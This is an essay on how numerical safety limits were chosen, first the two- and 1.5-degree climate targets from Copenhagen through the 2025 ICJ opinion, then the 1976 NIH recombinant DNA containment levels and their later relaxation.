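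The reasoning was not entirely circular, because some scientists had recommended two degrees and the IPCC had cited them. The IPCC's evidence gave good reasons to prefer less warming to more, but it did not single out two degrees above pre-industrial levels. The IPCC chapter on emission paths concluded that avoiding many of the most serious effects would mean staying below two degrees above 1990 levels, which it converted to 2.6 degrees above pre-industrial levels. Hansen's limit of one degree above 2000 levels works out at well under two degrees above pre-industrial levels. Leaders nonetheless claimed to be recognising a limit that scientists had already set, when they could have written that scientists had described the risks and governments had decided how much risk to accept.

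### What the leaders left out

Besides a temperature limit, the working text at Copenhagen included options for cutting global emissions by 50, 85 or 95 percent by 2050, for developed countries to cut theirs by more than 100 percent by 2040, and for emissions to peak in 2015. One bracketed phrase would have put equal access to the atmosphere ahead of any limit. The UNFCCC accord included none of these numbers, and the leaders agreed only that emissions should peak "as soon as possible". They also did not state a baseline for the two degrees, although both July declarations had specified pre-industrial levels.

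The two-degree target remained. It was the easiest formulation to understand and, according to Cointe and colleagues, the least directly binding. The EU had always proposed it as part of a package, with a limit on greenhouse gas concentration, a peak year for emissions and cuts for each group of countries. Its negotiators expected that a government accepting the temperature would have to accept the rest. In practice, a country could accept two degrees and choose from the scientific literature the assumptions that most reduced its own share of the cuts. This suited the United States, whose politics limited what it could promise in the short term, and China and India, which refused commitments until the rich countries did more. China had tried to make energy efficiency the benchmark, but few supported it.

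Cointe and colleagues have good evidence for the shift from concentrations to temperature. They counted terms in a large collection of scientific papers, submissions and negotiating texts, and found that mentions of two degrees came to far outnumber mentions of concentrations once serious bargaining began. They admit that the counting tool was at an early stage, and a count can't show why anyone preferred temperature. Their account of motives relies on an interview and the course of the bargaining. The outcome of the July summit fits that account, since the major economies named a temperature limit but, for 2050 emissions, promised only to go on working to "identify a global goal".

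The full conference did not adopt the accord but agreed to "take note" of it and let governments sign up individually. An earlier aim of making it legally binding had been dropped, according to *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a summary by C2ES, an American policy institute. A year later, in Cancún, the parties included the two-degree limit in a formal decision over Bolivia's objection. They also restored the pre-industrial baseline and ordered a review, due by 2015, of whether the limit should be 1.5 degrees.

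### What a tenth of a degree is worth

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before it reaches a given level of warming. It turns a temperature limit into a quantity that governments can plan with. The conversion is possible because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Each additional tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, but the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of it, and the two effects roughly cancel.

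The IPCC's 2021 assessment put the slope of the line at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63. A tenth of a degree is therefore worth

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes

The world emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, including emissions from clearing forests, so this is a little over five years' worth. Across the likely range of slopes, it could be from 160 to 370 billion tonnes.

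Published budgets give a slightly lower figure. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated that from the start of 2026 the world could emit 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for an even chance of staying within 1.5 degrees, and 1,055 billion for the same chance of staying within two. The difference is 885 billion tonnes for half a degree, or about 177 billion per tenth of a degree, which is closer to four years of emissions than five. Methane and other gases account for most of the discrepancy. Scenarios with more carbon dioxide also tend to have more warming from those gases, which leaves less room for carbon dioxide.

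At this rate, choices that looked like rounding in the 1990s correspond to very large amounts of emissions. The half-degree margin that WBGU added for generosity corresponds to about 1,100 billion tonnes, more than 25 years of present emissions. Confusing a 1990 baseline with a pre-industrial one, a difference of 0.6 degrees, corresponds to about 1,300 billion tonnes. Scientists are also unsure, by roughly a tenth of a degree, how much the world had already warmed before the 1850 to 1900 baseline period, and that uncertainty corresponds to more emissions than remain in the budget for 1.5 degrees.

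The budget also showed that any temperature limit requires net emissions of carbon dioxide to fall to about zero, because cumulative emissions otherwise keep growing. According to Cointe and colleagues, when budgets were still a proposal the political scientist Oliver Geden granted that the idea was elegant but thought it politically impractical, because it was too rigid and the IPCC would probably have to recalculate the budget in each new report. He was right about the recalculation. In 2018 better methods raised the IPCC's estimate of the remaining budget for 1.5 degrees by about 300 billion tonnes, or some seven years of emissions, and later revisions reversed much of that increase. Governments have never agreed how to divide the budget between countries, so each can still regard its own plans as compatible with the limit.

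### The island states' demand

At Copenhagen, the small island states and the least developed countries asked for a limit of 1.5 degrees, and Bolivia asked for one degree. The island states asked for 1.5 because even warming of less than two degrees threatens the reefs, fresh water and eventually the land of countries built on coral atolls. They also emit very little, so they had few costs of their own to weigh against a tighter limit.

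Countries seeking a lower limit secured the last paragraph of the Copenhagen Accord, which called for an assessment by 2015 that would consider strengthening the goal, "including in relation to temperature rises of 1.5 degrees Celsius". This put a second number into the official record and set a date for discussing it, though at the time it looked like a minor concession. The Cancún Agreements then made the review a formal obligation.

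The main part of the review was the structured expert dialogue, which ran from June 2013 to February 2015. IPCC authors and other specialists presented evidence at a series of meetings and took questions from government delegates. Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China, who ran the dialogue, published their report in the spring of 2015. They kept a temperature limit as the type of target because they found that it served its purpose well. But they rejected the idea of two degrees as a "guardrail" up to which warming is safe. They recommended that governments treat it as a "defence line" and said that less warming would be preferable.

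They wrote that the science on 1.5 degrees was less robust, but that governments should still try to push the limit as low as possible. Researchers had run few scenarios that stayed so low, partly because governments had spent years asking about two degrees. The dialogue therefore produced a strong case that two degrees was too lenient and a much weaker one for replacing it with 1.5. Its evidence about damage was also compatible with a limit of 1.6 or 1.3.

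### Paris, and the science that came afterwards

More than a hundred countries supported 1.5 degrees by the Paris conference in December 2015. Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, had assembled a "high ambition coalition" of vulnerable states and European governments, which the United States joined during the talks. Saudi Arabia and some other oil producers resisted the lower figure, and India worried about its effect on countries that still had to grow out of poverty.

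Article 2 of the Paris Agreement is a compromise that contains both numbers. The parties aim at holding warming to "well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels" and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 degrees. "Holding" is stronger than "pursuing efforts", so on a plain reading two degrees was still the firmer limit, and the undefined words "well below" made it stricter. The drafters set no dates for either number and did not rule out temporarily exceeding 1.5 degrees. In the final days they also dropped percentage cuts for 2050 from the draft, promising instead to balance greenhouse gas emissions and removals in the second half of the century.

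In the decision that accompanies the treaty, the parties stated that the treaty's article on loss and damage, meaning the harm that countries can no longer avoid, provides no basis for liability or compensation. Rich countries had insisted on this, and many observers believed that island states accepted it in exchange for the reference to 1.5 degrees.

In the same decision the parties invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5 degrees. It appeared in October 2018, almost three years after governments had put the number in a treaty. The report compared the effects of 1.5 and two degrees of warming. It projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5 degrees and by more than 99 percent at two. The Arctic Ocean would be free of ice in about one summer per century at 1.5 degrees and at least one per decade at two. Sea level in 2100 would be about ten centimetres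 lower at 1.5 degrees than at two, which would expose up to ten million fewer people to the risks of sea level rise. To stay at 1.5 degrees with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

These findings give the 1.5-degree goal better scientific support than the two-degree goal had when governments adopted it. They show that 1.5 is safer than two, but they compare two values that governments had already chosen, and a comparison of 1.2 with 1.5 would presumably have favoured 1.2. Choosing a limit also depends on how fast societies can cut emissions and on who bears the cost.

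The report still had great influence, mainly because many governments and companies adopted its net-zero date as their own target. But at the United Nations conference in Katowice that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the parties "welcome" the report, which the parties had requested. Three years later, in Glasgow, governments resolved to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, reasoning that the effects would be much smaller than at two degrees. They did so again in Dubai in 2023.

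### The court's reading in 2025

Those later resolutions gained legal significance on 23 July 2025, when the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave its advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. Pacific law students had started the campaign for the opinion, and Vanuatu persuaded the General Assembly to request it.

The judges had to decide what the Paris Agreement's temperature goal was, since the text contains two numbers. Under the general law of treaties, what the parties later agree about a treaty's meaning counts in interpreting it. The judges applied this rule to the decisions from Glasgow and Dubai and concluded that 1.5 degrees had become the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". The wording of Article 2 had not changed since 2015, but pursuing efforts to limit warming to 1.5 degrees now took priority over the less demanding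 aim of staying well below two degrees.

The court also strengthened the goal's effect on individual countries. The judges held that countries have limited discretion over their national climate plans, although many governments had argued that they could put whatever they liked in them. Each plan must reflect a country's highest possible ambition, and the plans together must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. The judges also held that states have duties under customary international law, which applies to countries outside the treaty. A state that breaches its obligations may have to stop the conduct and, if an injured state can show a sufficient causal link between the breach and its injury, pay reparation.

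An advisory opinion does not bind anyone, and the court did not calculate how much of the remaining carbon budget any country may use. A claimant would still have to prove that a government's plan fell short, which is hard without an agreed way to share the effort among countries. The opinion is most likely to matter in national courts, where judges can cite it when they interpret their own governments' duties.

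### Warming and overshoot in 2026

The goal became firmer in law as the world was about to miss it. The World Meteorological Organization put the average global temperature at about 1.55 degrees above the 1850 to 1900 level in 2024 and about 1.44 degrees above it in 2025. Neither figure shows whether the world has broken the limit, because natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can change a single year's average by a tenth of a degree or more. The IPCC judges a breach by a twenty-year average, so scientists can confirm one only about a decade after it happens, unless they combine past measurements with forecasts.

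Piers Forster and colleagues, who update the IPCC's main indicators every year, separate human-caused warming from natural swings. They estimated it at 1.36 degrees in 2024 and found it rising by about 0.27 degrees a decade. At that rate, it would be roughly 1.4 degrees in 2026 and reach 1.5 around the end of the decade. The remaining budget that Health Policy Watch reported, three years of emissions, would run out at about the same time.

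Most of the argument is now about overshoot, which means passing 1.5 degrees and later bringing the temperature back down. The IPCC had noted in 2007, before the Paris Agreement, that paths which temporarily exceed a limit look cheaper once economists discount later costs, but that they also speed up warming. Climate Analytics, a research institute that has long advised small island states, fears that UNEP will make people apathetic by describing a breach as inevitable. Coastal planners need an honest forecast, but a government told that the target is lost may conclude that it no longer has to try. Neither the treaty nor the court's opinion sets the goal aside once warming passes it, and every further tenth of a degree adds to the damage.

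Bringing the temperature back down would be slow. If removing carbon dioxide cools the planet about as much as emitting it warms the planet, lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree means removing some 220 billion tonnes after emissions have reached net zero. People currently remove about two billion tonnes a year, almost entirely by planting and restoring forests. At five times that rate, each tenth of a degree would take about 22 years. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that even if the temperature came back down, the sea would go on rising for centuries and extinct species would not come back.

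## How the laboratory containment levels were set, 1974 to 1976

The molecular biologists who wrote the containment rules graded precautions without knowing whether the hazard existed. Nobody had ever seen a gene-splicing experiment produce anything dangerous, so they had no equivalent of the record of past temperatures that WBGU could consult when it looked for a tolerable limit on warming.

The experiments used recombinant DNA, which scientists make in a test tube by joining DNA from different organisms. They cut the DNA of a toad, for example, with an enzyme that breaks it at particular sites and leaves ends that can rejoin. They then insert the pieces into a vector, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterial chromosome), which carries the pieces into a host cell. The host was usually *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. As it multiplies,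 it copies the toad's DNA along with its own. In a "shotgun" experiment, scientists insert fragments of an animal's entire DNA without knowing which genes they contain.

### Why nobody could measure the hazard

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) lists eight steps that would have to occur before such a bacterium could poison anyone. The bacterium must carry a foreign gene, escape, survive, settle somewhere it can multiply, and reach another living thing in sufficient numbers. The gene must code for a harmful protein, and the bacterium must read the gene and make enough of the protein to do damage. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the chance of harm is the product of eight probabilities.

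For a hypothetical low-risk experiment, NIH suggested a probability of 1 for the first step, and one in a hundred, one in ten thousand and one in a million for the next three:

1 × 10^-2 × 10^-4 × 10^-6 = 10^-12

It had no data for the other four steps and assumed the worst, a probability of 1 for each. The result was a risk of one in a trillion for a single bacterium, but NIH pointed out that the number of bacteria in the experiment matters too. A dense culture holds about a billion cells per millilitre, so one litre contains a trillion and would, by this arithmetic, produce one harmful event on average. The real risk was almost certainly lower, since those four steps are far from certain to happen, but nobody could tell whether it was ten times or a billion times lower.

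Experience would not have settled the matter quickly. No general test could distinguish an escaped organism from the natural bacteria around it. If the foreign gene caused cancer, years might pass before anyone fell ill, and by then the organism might have spread too far to eradicate.

Foreign genes usually slow a bacterium's growth, which gave some grounds for optimism. NIH calculated that a new strain that made up 90 percent of a population but grew 10 percent more slowly than its natural rival would shrink to one part in a million within 207 generations. At one generation an hour, that is a little over eight days. A gene for antibiotic resistance, however, could help its carrier spread.

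### The schemes already in use

American laboratories had long experience with ordinary germs and several ways of grading them. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, sorted disease agents into four classes by their danger to people. Class 1 agents posed little or no hazard under ordinary handling, while class 4 agents were extremely dangerous to laboratory staff or could cause serious epidemics. CDC also had a fifth class, for foreign animal diseases, which was based instead on import law and policy.

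The CDC's 1974 laboratory safety handbook listed 31 combinations of practices, equipment and building features. The National Cancer Institute used only three levels (low, moderate and high) for research on viruses that cause tumours.

The Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced the first containment scheme for recombinant DNA itself. About 150 people attended, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The scientists agreed on four grades of risk (minimal, low, moderate and high), each with a matching level of containment, and recommended putting off a few experiments.

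They treated their assignments as provisional, and some changed a great deal within sixteen months. For example, according to NIH, the Asilomar recommendations allowed researchers to insert a non-cancer-causing piece of the monkey virus SV40 into an *E. coli* plasmid under minimal containment. NIH's own Guidelines required P3 or P4 for the same experiment.

### How the committee arrived at four

NIH set up an advisory committee in October 1974, as the scientists who called for the pause had asked. It held its first meeting immediately after Asilomar and recommended the conference's scheme as a stopgap. David Hogness, a Stanford biochemist who had signed the call for a pause, led the first drafting group. The committee revised his group's draft at Woods Hole in July 1975 and then received many critical letters, most complaining that the rules were too lax.

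Elizabeth Kutter, a biophysicist, led a second drafting group. In December the members met at La Jolla, where they had all three versions set out line by line and voted on them item by item. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had co-signed the first public warning in 1973, described the Guidelines as the result of a year and a half of intensive work.

By the summer of 1976, fifteen of the committee's sixteen members were scientists or physicians. The other was a professor of government, whom NIH had appointed after the committee asked for a non-scientist. Fredrickson also consulted a broader panel, with experts in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, and sent several disputed points back to the committee. He then issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976 with the agreement of two senior health officials. NIH (1976) announced that they took effect that day for its own laboratories and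 those it funded.

The committee gave two reasons for using only four levels of physical containment. Nobody could assess the hazards accurately enough to justify a finer scale, and combining the physical levels with a separate biological scale could make the rules more flexible. These are good reasons for a short scale, but they would support three or five levels about equally well. The committee also noted that its levels approximated those of CDC and Asilomar. CDC's four classes therefore served as an anchor, which was sensible because microbiologists already knew how to work with them.

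### What each level required

| Level | The room | Working rules |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary laboratory, open to the public | Work on open benches; eating discouraged; sucking liquid into a pipette by mouth permitted, through a cotton plug |
| P2 | Ordinary laboratory with limited access during experiments | No eating or mouth pipetting; laboratory coats; safety cabinets for procedures that release many fine droplets |
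| P3 | Separated from public areas, with air flowing inwards | Gloves; all work in open vessels inside safety cabinets |
| P4 | Separate building or completely isolated area, with airlocks and treated exhaust air | Work inside gas-tight cabinets with built-in gloves; full change of clothes; a shower on leaving |

Costs rose steeply at the higher containment levels. Most laboratories already had what P1 and P2 required. NIH estimated that P3 would require one safety cabinet for every three workers, at about $5,000 per cabinet, and new ventilation at about $200 per square foot. A P4 facility with two small laboratory rooms would cost roughly $750,000, and fewer than 30 sites in the country could potentially qualify. Many biologists therefore couldn't do experiments assigned to P4.

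The physical precautions have a better basis than anything else in the Guidelines. After complaints that the draft was vague, W. Emmett Barkley, head of research safety at the National Cancer Institute, assembled safety specialists to revise this part. They could draw on decades of experience with dangerous germs. Safety cabinets, for instance, could cut a worker's exposure by a factor of 10,000.

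NIH also relied on an unpublished report by A. G. Wedum about the safety record at Fort Detrick, the army's former biological weapons centre. The report covered 36 laboratory outbreaks between 1925 and 1975, with more than 1,000 infections. Everyone infected had some connection to the laboratory, even though almost all the outbreaks happened where nobody had made a serious effort to control contaminated air and waste.

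This record is strong evidence that laboratory workers are most at risk, which justifies rules that protect them first, but it is weaker evidence that outsiders are safe. In 1973 a laboratory assistant in London caught smallpox at work and infected two people who were visiting another patient on her hospital ward, both of whom died. The record also covers only known germs. To apply it to recombinant bacteria, NIH had to assume that they would spread no more easily, and so it allowed only host bacteria that posed little or no hazard to begin with.

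### Weakened bacteria and the figure of 10^-8

Physical barriers depend on people using them properly, so the Guidelines added biological containment, which relies on hosts and vectors that are unlikely to survive if they escape. The standard host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had kept for decades. It does not usually settle in a healthy human bowel, even after someone swallows a large dose.

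At the lowest level, EK1, the experimenter used K-12 with one of several existing vectors. EK2 required a host and vector with genetic defects that made survival outside the laboratory much less likely. The chance of a cloned piece of DNA surviving in a natural or otherwise unfavourable environment could be no greater than one in a hundred million (10^-8). An EK3 system had to meet the same standard and pass independent tests in animals and other relevant environments. The committee approved the first EK2 system in April 1976, when no EK3 system existed.

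EK2's 10^-8 limit applies to each cell, so the number of survivors depends on the size of the culture. A 100-millilitre flask at a billion cells per millilitre contains 10^11 cells. If the whole flask spilled, about 1,000 cells could still propagate the foreign DNA in a system that just met the standard. EK2 greatly reduced the risk from an escape but did not eliminate it.

Some commenters on the draft asked the committee to explain more fully how it had chosen this level and how laboratories should test for it. In response, the committee improved the description of the tests. Experimenters would track a genetic marker, preferably on the inserted DNA itself, and count how often it survived. Fredrickson discussed these tests at length in his reply but gave no reason for choosing 10^-8 over 10^-6 or 10^-10. The committee may have chosen 10^-8 partly for convenience, since a few millilitres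 of culture contain billions of cells and a biologist can find one survivor among a hundred million with ordinary equipment.

The 10^-8 figure was also less exact than it looked. According to NIH, the committee still had to define "survival" in terms of temperature, growth medium and other conditions. A strain might pass in one medium and fail in another, and Fredrickson thought it too early to standardise the tests. The standard was given with as little justification as the half-degree margin in WBGU's calculation, but it had the advantage that a laboratory could test a strain against it, publish the result and let others try to repeat it.

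### The ten-litre limit

The Guidelines ruled out "large-scale experiments (e.g., more than 10 liters of culture)" with recombinant DNA known to make harmful products, unless the committee expressly approved them. The committee could approve an experiment if the experimenter took special biological precautions and used equipment designed for large volumes. The "e.g." suggests that the drafters meant ten litres as an example of a large volume. But in listing the duties of the scientist in charge of a project, they wrote "i.e.", which makes ten litres a cut-off.

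Some limit on volume is reasonable because more cells mean more chances of escape. At a billion cells per millilitre, ten litres contain 10^13 cells, and an EK2 system that just met its standard would leave about 100,000 survivors after a complete spill. Five litres would leave about 50,000 and twenty about 200,000. The number of survivors rises in proportion to the volume, so this calculation gives no reason to set the limit at ten litres.

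Some investigators objected to the ten-litre limit, arguing that special equipment could contain larger volumes safely. NIH answered that the rule made the committee responsible for judging the containment. That explains why large experiments should be reviewed, but not why review should begin at ten litres. Because the committee could grant exceptions, the arbitrary limit did less harm than an absolute ban at the same volume would have done.

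### Assigning an experiment with mouse DNA

Suppose a biologist in July 1976 wants to insert fragments of a mouse's entire DNA into *E. coli* K-12. She first checks the list of prohibited experiments. It includes using DNA from the more dangerous disease agents or from cells known to carry them, deliberately creating recombinants that make potent toxins, and any release into the environment, but it does not include using DNA from healthy mouse tissue.

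She then finds the source of her DNA among the assignments for shotgun experiments:

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 + EK2, or P3 + EK3 |
| Primates, embryonic tissue or germ-line cells | P3 + EK2 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 + EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 + EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, embryonic tissue or germ-line cells | P2 + EK1 |
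| Plants, and insects or other simpler organisms | P2 + EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 + EK1 |

(The levels for frogs, plants and insects are higher if the species makes a potent toxin or carries a dangerous disease.)

Mice are non-primate mammals, so the experiment needs P3 and EK2. The biologist must work in a separated laboratory with inward airflow, handle open vessels in a safety cabinet, and use a host and vector that the committee has certified. Her institution's biohazards committee certifies the facilities and training, and the NIH panel that reviews her grant checks the containment level independently.

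She may drop one step on either scale, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1, if the DNA she wants makes up at least 99 percent of her sample and is free of harmful genes. The committee explained that enriched DNA leaves fewer clones to search, which lowers the chance of picking up a harmful gene by accident. NIH added that standard laboratory methods could reach 99 percent. Once she has isolated a fragment and analysed it thoroughly, she may apply to NIH to continue at P2 with EK1.

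The two options for primate DNA, P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, imply that one step of physical containment is equivalent to one step of biological containment. Nobody could have measured whether they were equivalent, because there was no EK3 system to test.

### Closeness to humans as a measure of danger

The containment levels for animal DNA were stricter the more closely the animal was related to humans. Fredrickson's first reason was that a bacterium carrying DNA from a close relative might make a hormone or enzyme resembling a human one. He mentioned a "rogue" bacterium that produced insulin, which would be useful in a factory but possibly dangerous if it could live outside one. In 1976, however, nobody had shown that a bacterium could accurately read an animal gene. The closest result was with yeast DNA, which had enabled some *E. coli* cells to grow without a nutrient they normally needed.

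Fredrickson considered a second reason more concrete. The tissues of animals closely related to humans may contain viruses that can infect people, and a shotgun experiment could copy the viral DNA along with the animal's own. This also explains the lower containment levels for embryonic tissue, which is less likely to contain such viruses.

Hogness added a third argument, that foreign DNA is more likely to insert itself into human chromosomes if the two have similar sequences. Studies had found considerable similarity between humans and other primates, much less between primates and other mammals, and a little between primates and birds. They detected no significant similarity between primates and cold-blooded vertebrates. This pattern fits the drop from P3 for birds to P2 for frogs.

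The similarity measurements were real, but the link between similarity and harm was conjecture. Nobody knew how often bacterial DNA entered human cells outside the laboratory, or what it would do there. Relatedness is also a poor guide to some obvious dangers, since some snakes, insects and bacteria make deadly poisons despite being only distantly related to us. The committee covered these cases with separate rules on toxins and disease, which address known harms better than the ranking does.

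The members didn't always agree about the evidence either. They approved the lowest level for frog embryos by eight votes to four. In their introduction to the Guidelines, they admitted that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known without experiments.

### Objections from both sides

Critics who found the rules too weak argued that scientists should have to show the danger was minimal before going ahead. They said an escaped organism could multiply, so an accident might be irreversible. Many objected especially to the use of *E. coli*, because its relatives live in people and readily exchange genes with other bacteria. Some wanted to ban its use or set a deadline for replacing it.

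Fredrickson refused to set a deadline. He argued that biologists knew K-12 better than any other organism and that a new host would raise the same questions. This is a fair defence of K-12 as the best host then available. NIH also agreed to support work on alternatives, such as a soil bacterium that does not normally live in people.

The use of animal viruses as vectors drew more comment than anything else in the Guidelines, and many people were especially concerned about SV40. The virus causes cancer in laboratory animals, and millions of people had received it by accident in early polio vaccines, though researchers had found little evidence that it made people ill. Critics wanted NIH to ban it as a vector. The committee, with one member dissenting, allowed experimenters to use defective forms of the virus, in most cases at P4.

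Other commentators thought the rules exaggerated the danger and would delay useful research, including work on making insulin and human growth hormone. Some argued that gut bacteria are constantly exposed to DNA from dead animal cells, so any harmful combinations that could arise and survive would already exist. Their opponents replied that there might be a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms, which scientists were now crossing for the first time. Fredrickson wrote that "we do not know" which view was correct. The lack of obvious recombinants in nature was consistent with both views, since they might never have formed or might have formed and died out.

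He rejected the most cautious option, requiring P4 for every experiment, because so few P4 laboratories existed that it would have amounted to a ban on much of the work. He also refused to merge P1 with P2, because he thought controls should match a reasonable estimate of the hazard. The committee had allowed for uncertainty in its principles. It said that containment for each type of experiment should start at its highest level and change only when the evidence about the risk or the methods changed, with a review at least once a year. Within a few years, NIH had used that provision to relax most of the assignments.

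## How the containment rules became binding and were then relaxed

The 1976 rules were guidelines, which have less legal force than regulations. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls that their verbs tended to be "shoulds", though some became "shalls" after a public hearing. NIH enforced the guidelines by making compliance a condition of its grants, and each university's biosafety committee oversaw the work.

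Scientists took the condition seriously. Early in 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid, but still had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee.

### Agencies, cities and companies

Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded. Extending them to private companies was harder. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law, and Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* counts 16 bills introduced in Congress that year. None reached the floor of either house. Scientists had lobbied hard against them, and Fredrickson thought legislators gradually lost interest. Most companies followed the rules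 voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), and from January 1980 they could register their experiments with NIH.

Some state and local governments made the NIH rules law. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board. Its members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH rules, with a few additions. The council agreed in February 1977. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the rules mandatory, as did New York State and Maryland.

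### Adoption abroad

The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading scientists, acted before NIH had issued its final text. In February 1976, its advisory committee proposed the NIH draft as the framework for Western Europe (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). European biologists feared falling behind the Americans, and common rules would keep them from being at a competitive disadvantage. The new European laboratory in Heidelberg built a high-containment facility, but it soon became obsolete because governments relaxed the rules.

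Britain wrote its own rules. Fredrickson contrasts the long American code with the British preference for minimum rules that would develop case by case, like common law. At the end of the 1970s British regulators also adopted a scheme devised by the biologist Sydney Brenner, who had helped to organise Asilomar. Scientists estimated the chance that the foreign DNA would reach vulnerable cells, how much of its protein the bacterium would make, and how much damage the protein could do. They multiplied the three estimates to find the containment category, instead of basing it on how closely an animal was related to humans. Many of the estimates were guesses, but critics could at least see which ones to dispute.

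### Thirty months without a revision

Fredrickson judged that the American rules needed revising within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. NIH had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for making them. The scientists also contributed to the delay by preferring decisions from NIH, because they didn't want colleagues on local committees to second-guess their experiments. NIH then had to approve every change to a project already under way.

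Environmental law caused further delay. NIH had issued the rules before completing the environmental impact statement that federal law might require, and in May 1977 it faced two lawsuits. In one, Friends of the Earth tried to stop all recombinant DNA research. In the other, the plaintiff tried to block an experiment NIH had designed to measure the risk, but in March 1978 a court refused to stop it.

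NIH published a proposed revision in September 1977 and held a two-day hearing that December. It published a second version in July 1978, mailed it to more than 2,500 people and received 170 responses. After another hearing, it issued the new rules in December 1978, effective 2 January 1979. The new rules lowered the containment level for most kinds of experiment and exempted those that NIH considered least hazardous.

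The revision also changed who made the decisions. The NIH committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about matters such as law, public health or the environment. Each local committee needed at least two members from outside the institution.

The 1978 rules finally included a revision procedure. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH would publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a committee meeting. Committee members discussed the proposal in public and voted. The NIH director, or later a deputy, made the final decision and published it. Under this procedure, NIH amended the rules about every three months. Fredrickson notes that the new text also allowed for the rules to be eliminated eventually.

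### Could laboratory *E. coli* cause an epidemic?

The 1976 committee had lacked experts on infection in particular, and NIH sought advice from such experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. The main question was whether recombinant DNA could turn K-12, the standard laboratory strain of E. coli, into a germ that could cause epidemics.

The specialists did not think that adding genes to K-12, the laboratory strain, would enable it to cause an epidemic. To do so, a gut bacterium must survive stomach acid, persist in the bowel, damage its host and spread to other people, and each ability usually depends on several genes. Talbot points out that an experimenter normally adds no more than one gene to a bacterium that has thousands. Researchers had also deliberately given K-12 genes that help harmful strains cause disease, without making it dangerous.

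Accounts of the consensus differ. Talbot reports that the experts considered K-12 harmless and thought inserted DNA could not turn it into a pathogen at all. Fredrickson writes only that it was unlikely to become an *epidemic* pathogen. Fredrickson's version leaves open whether a bacterium might make one laboratory worker ill or pass its foreign DNA to a hardier strain. Some participants complained afterwards that people were reading too much into the agreement.

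At a second meeting, in Ascot, England, in January 1978, virologists concluded that viral DNA inside K-12 was no more dangerous than the virus it came from, and usually less so. A virus has a coat that gets it into animal cells, but a bacterium carrying the viral DNA would have to release it in the right place, and a cell would then have to take it up.

### Polyoma DNA in mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested this reasoning directly, in the experiment that the second lawsuit was meant to stop. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus, because a tiny dose is enough to infect a mouse, which then produces antibodies that a blood test can detect. The test should therefore detect an infection even if the bacteria delivered only a little working virus.

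They and their colleagues inserted the complete DNA of the virus into plasmids and into lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew these in weakened K-12, fed or injected the products into mice, and later tested the animals' blood. The rules classed the experiment as so hazardous that they had to do it in a P4 laboratory.

They published the main results in *Science* in March 1979. Living bacteria that carried one copy of the viral DNA in a plasmid infected no mice, whether swallowed or injected. The DNA itself still worked, because it caused infections when the researchers cut it out of the plasmid and injected it alone. Lambda carrying two copies joined end to end infected some mice when injected, probably because a cell can recombine the two copies to release one complete viral genome. Even so, the cloned DNA was many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus.

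The experiment was well designed for its purpose because it used a hazard certain to be present and an animal very sensitive to it. It provided a measurement in place of guesses about several steps in the eight-step chain NIH had drawn up in 1976. But it tested only one virus in one species and could not show what would happen if a bacterium made a hormone or toxin inside a person.

### From lower levels to exemption

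| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower levels for most experiments; first exemptions; a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for some K-12 experiments; many K-12 researchers no longer had to send NIH the details |
| November 1980 | Lower physical containment for more hosts; fewer notifications |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
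| April 1982 | Shorter, simpler rules, still mandatory for institutions with NIH money |

According to Johnson, about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the exemption of July 1981 covered most of the field. The exemption excluded some work, including large cultures and the cloning of genes for potent toxins. A biologist who needed P3 and EK2 containment to clone mouse DNA in July 1976 could generally do the same work five years later in an ordinary laboratory, without NIH's permission.

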